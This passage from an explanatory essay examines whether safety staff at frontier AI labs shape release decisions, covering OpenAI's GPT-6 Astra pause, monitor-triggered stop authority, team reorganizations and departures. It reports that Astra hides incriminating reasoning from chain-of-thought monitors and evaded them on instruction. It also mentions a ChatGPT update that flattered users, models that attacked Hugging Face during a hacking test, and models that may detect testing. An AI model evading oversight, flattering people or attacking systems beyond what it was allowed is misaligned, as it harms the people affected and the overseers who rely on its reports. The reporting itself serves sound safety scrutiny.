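Some of the influence may date back to December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of the framework and no model was close to the Critical threshold. Whoever wrote that threshold helped to shape the 2026 decision, even if they had changed jobs by then. Safety staff can probably get a rule adopted more easily years before it affects a product than when a product is waiting for release.

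Safety staff may also have had influence because they could leave. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. That is an outsider's guess, but many employees were openly worried. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development.

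The slowdown also gave safety staff a new power. When OpenAI's automated monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a form of stop authority, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA did when it brought Starliner home empty. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. It has not published how often anyone has paused a run.

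OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a known weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. Astra evaded the monitors in some tests where researchers told it to. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who looked for the cause of this decline, later urged OpenAI not to pursue developments that would make it worse. But Korbak has not said publicly that he or anyone else objected to releasing Astra, so this is not a documented case of managers overruling safety staff.

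### Other releases and a warning that failed

Four days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios. In November it nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve such decisions, presumably agreed to both, but the public record would look the same whether the officer had persuaded the chief executive or simply gone along.

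Anthropic has also limited releases without stopping them. Like OpenAI, it has given some models to selected partners first, according to Axios. Safety staff very likely helped design such limits, but that doesn't show whether the company would have released the models to everyone at once without those staff.

The clearest public case at Google is the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, as reported in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (April 2025). Fortune said this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases the usual process did not delay the release, but it is unclear whether any employee objected.

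OpenAI has admitted to overruling its testers at least once, though over a less dangerous problem. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. The company wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because automated tests and the reactions of trial users were good. It called this the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behavior could block future launches even when quantitative results were good.

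In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who opposed allowing AI erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The report is evidence that she objected, but not that her objection changed the product or led to her firing.

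### Six reorganizations in just over two years

OpenAI has repeatedly moved its safety work between teams:

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, which studied how to keep smarter-than-human AI safe | OpenAI dissolved the team, and both leaders left |
| October 2024 | AGI readiness, which advised on preparing for AI that matches people at most tasks | The leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and other departments absorbed the team |
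| Spring 2025 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | The head moved to healthcare work, and several teams shared the work |
| Early 2026 | Mission alignment, which promoted OpenAI's stated mission | Its seven staff moved to other teams |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | OpenAI merged them with research, and the head of safety systems left |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness again | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies |

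Obsolete reported the 2024 and 2025 changes, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news of that team's end. The merger of July 2026 put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the safety organization had come under a research leader. Chen told staff in a memo that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint.

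OpenAI and the Financial Times describe much the same arrangement for the preparedness team's work but disagree about whether it is still a team. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams now held responsibility for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and it has not withdrawn its story. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

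OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, but he later moved within the company to study AI that improves itself. He was at least the third person to lead preparedness since late 2023. Someone in even a well-designed post may have little influence without time to learn whom to persuade.

### Inside the research teams or apart from them

The Next Web gives the main argument for OpenAI's new structure, which is that a central safety team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. Specialists who work beside the engineers see problems earlier, when they are easier to fix. The evidence on embedded advisors somewhat supports this argument. A pharmacist on a ward round can suggest a different dose before the physician orders the drug, and a safety researcher who helps plan a training run can likewise change the run without having to ask for a delay.

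However, Chen is responsible for the pace of research and now also supervises the people who might ask him to slow it down. NASA had a similar problem before the Columbia accident, when the shuttle program funded the safety work that was supposed to check it. Splitting the work by subject also makes it easier to overlook a model that falls just short of the threshold in several areas. When a single team is responsible for the assessment, regulators and employees know whom to ask about it afterward.

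The Astra slowdown doesn't settle the matter. It came about a week after the reported breakup, so supporters can credit the new arrangement, while critics can say that the tests and the threshold came from the old one. The Next Web proposes waiting to see whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers the need for it. But a long period without a pause could mean either that a lab's models were safe or that nobody noticed the danger.

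OpenAI's internal records would be more informative. The company could compare how long a worrying test result took to reach the Safety Advisory Group before and after July 2026, and how often the plan changed as a result. It could also track the share of serious problems that METR and the other outside evaluators find but its own staff had not raised. These evaluators only arrived late in 2026, so there is no earlier figure, but a rising share over the coming years would suggest that the internal teams were missing more or saying less.

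### Interviews with ethics and safety staff

Researchers had described many of these problems years earlier among responsible-AI staff, who mostly work on issues such as bias and privacy in ordinary products. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed people in charge of ethics at Silicon Valley companies and found that the interviewees tended to fit ethics into the industry's existing beliefs, for example that technology can solve the problems it creates and that the market limits what a company can afford to do.

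Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. They found that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Employees often did responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, with no agreed measure of success that would earn them credit for it.

Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies organized work around product launches, which made ethics hard to prioritize. The companies also rewarded results that could be expressed as metrics, which ethics work rarely produced. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Raising a concern therefore carried a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.

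OpenAI's recent history fits this account closely. The important difference is that frontier safety frameworks give safety staff written thresholds to point to, and the Astra decision suggests that a test result set against such a threshold can carry more weight than the impressions of the testers who doubted the ChatGPT update. All three studies rely on what practitioners say about their own influence, though, and none compares companies where ethics staff had authority with similar companies where they did not.

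More recent evidence from the frontier labs comes mostly from individual accounts rather than systematic interviews. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was split up inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised". Staff who don't know about a commitment will find it hard to hold a decision-maker to it.

*Pacing the Frontier* is broader, but it is a petition, so it can't show what share of employees agree. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Even people with a large say in their companies' decisions evidently feel unable to slow down alone, which suggests that companies ignoring their advisors is only part of the problem.

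### What departing staff have said

When Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Obsolete adds that, according to Fortune, his team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. That is more telling than the general complaint because an investigator could check whether OpenAI delivered what it promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month before Leike, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of advanced AI remained by August. He described those who left as giving up individually rather than leaving together in protest.

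When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that no lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI offered to support his independent research. In 2025, when journalists asked about reports that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous".

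David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted the labs to work with the rigor of nuclear plants and thought OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson saw the process from inside, but someone who writes the report on a finished model may not see the earlier decisions that safety staff changed.

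Anthropic has also faced such a complaint. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left the company in early 2026, wrote of constant pressure inside the organization "to set aside what matters most", according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). The remark doesn't identify a decision that went wrong.

The most contested departures came in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI called the alleged mishandling a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing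 AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about model designs that are harder to monitor. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had asked IT to remove, and reported it within minutes. Korbak and Balesni say they dealt with outsiders as their jobs required, while the company was still writing the rules. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

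The firings could discourage others from speaking up even if OpenAI was justified, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say may avoid saying even things that are allowed. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid, but nobody has measured this. They also say that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the week they were dismissed, and they have little reason to flatter the company. They feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but the two signed a new agreement in November.

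People who leave unhappy are more likely to write essays about it than people who leave for a better job, and those who stay may keep quiet to protect their shares. These essays are therefore a poor guide to how often safety staff get their way. They are better evidence about specific facts that the company could confirm or refute, such as whether it broke a promise of computing power.

### Differences from hospitals, armies and space agencies

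The Amsterdam pharmacists could count errors in hundreds of orders, but a lab makes only a few major releases a year. Robinson's 12 launches were spread over three and a half years. Suppose that each launch has a 10% chance of a serious failure without effective safety staff and a 5% chance with them. The chance of no serious failure in 12 launches is then 28% without them and 54% with them, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the staff had halved the risk. The alerts that page OpenAI's staff are far more numerous, so researchers might learn more from them than from releases.

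There is also no agreed measure of a correct decision. An independent physician can check whether a dose was wrong, but nobody can say whether four weeks was the right delay for Astra. The lab sets the threshold and runs most of the tests, and the models may detect when they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable.

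Competition makes caution riskier for AI labs than for most hospitals. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals, while a physician who takes a pharmacist's advice doesn't lose the patient to a competitor. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Boeing is a closer comparison than intensive care because it also had a rival and a delivery schedule, and its record is less encouraging.

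Unlike most military lawyers and ward pharmacists, AI safety staff who own shares in their company can lose money when they delay a decision. But they can easily find work at a competitor, as Scandinaro did when leaving Anthropic for OpenAI. This makes their threats to resign more credible than those of an Army lawyer whose whole career lies in one institution, and may give them influence that their formal position does not.

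Finally, many of these advisors also help build the product. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems who left in July 2026, oversaw both training models to behave well and testing them for dangerous capabilities. People in such jobs can often fix a problem themselves instead of persuading somebody else, which makes their influence hard to trace. But they also end up evaluating their own work, and their tests can cause harm. The models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had turned off its usual production safeguards for that test.
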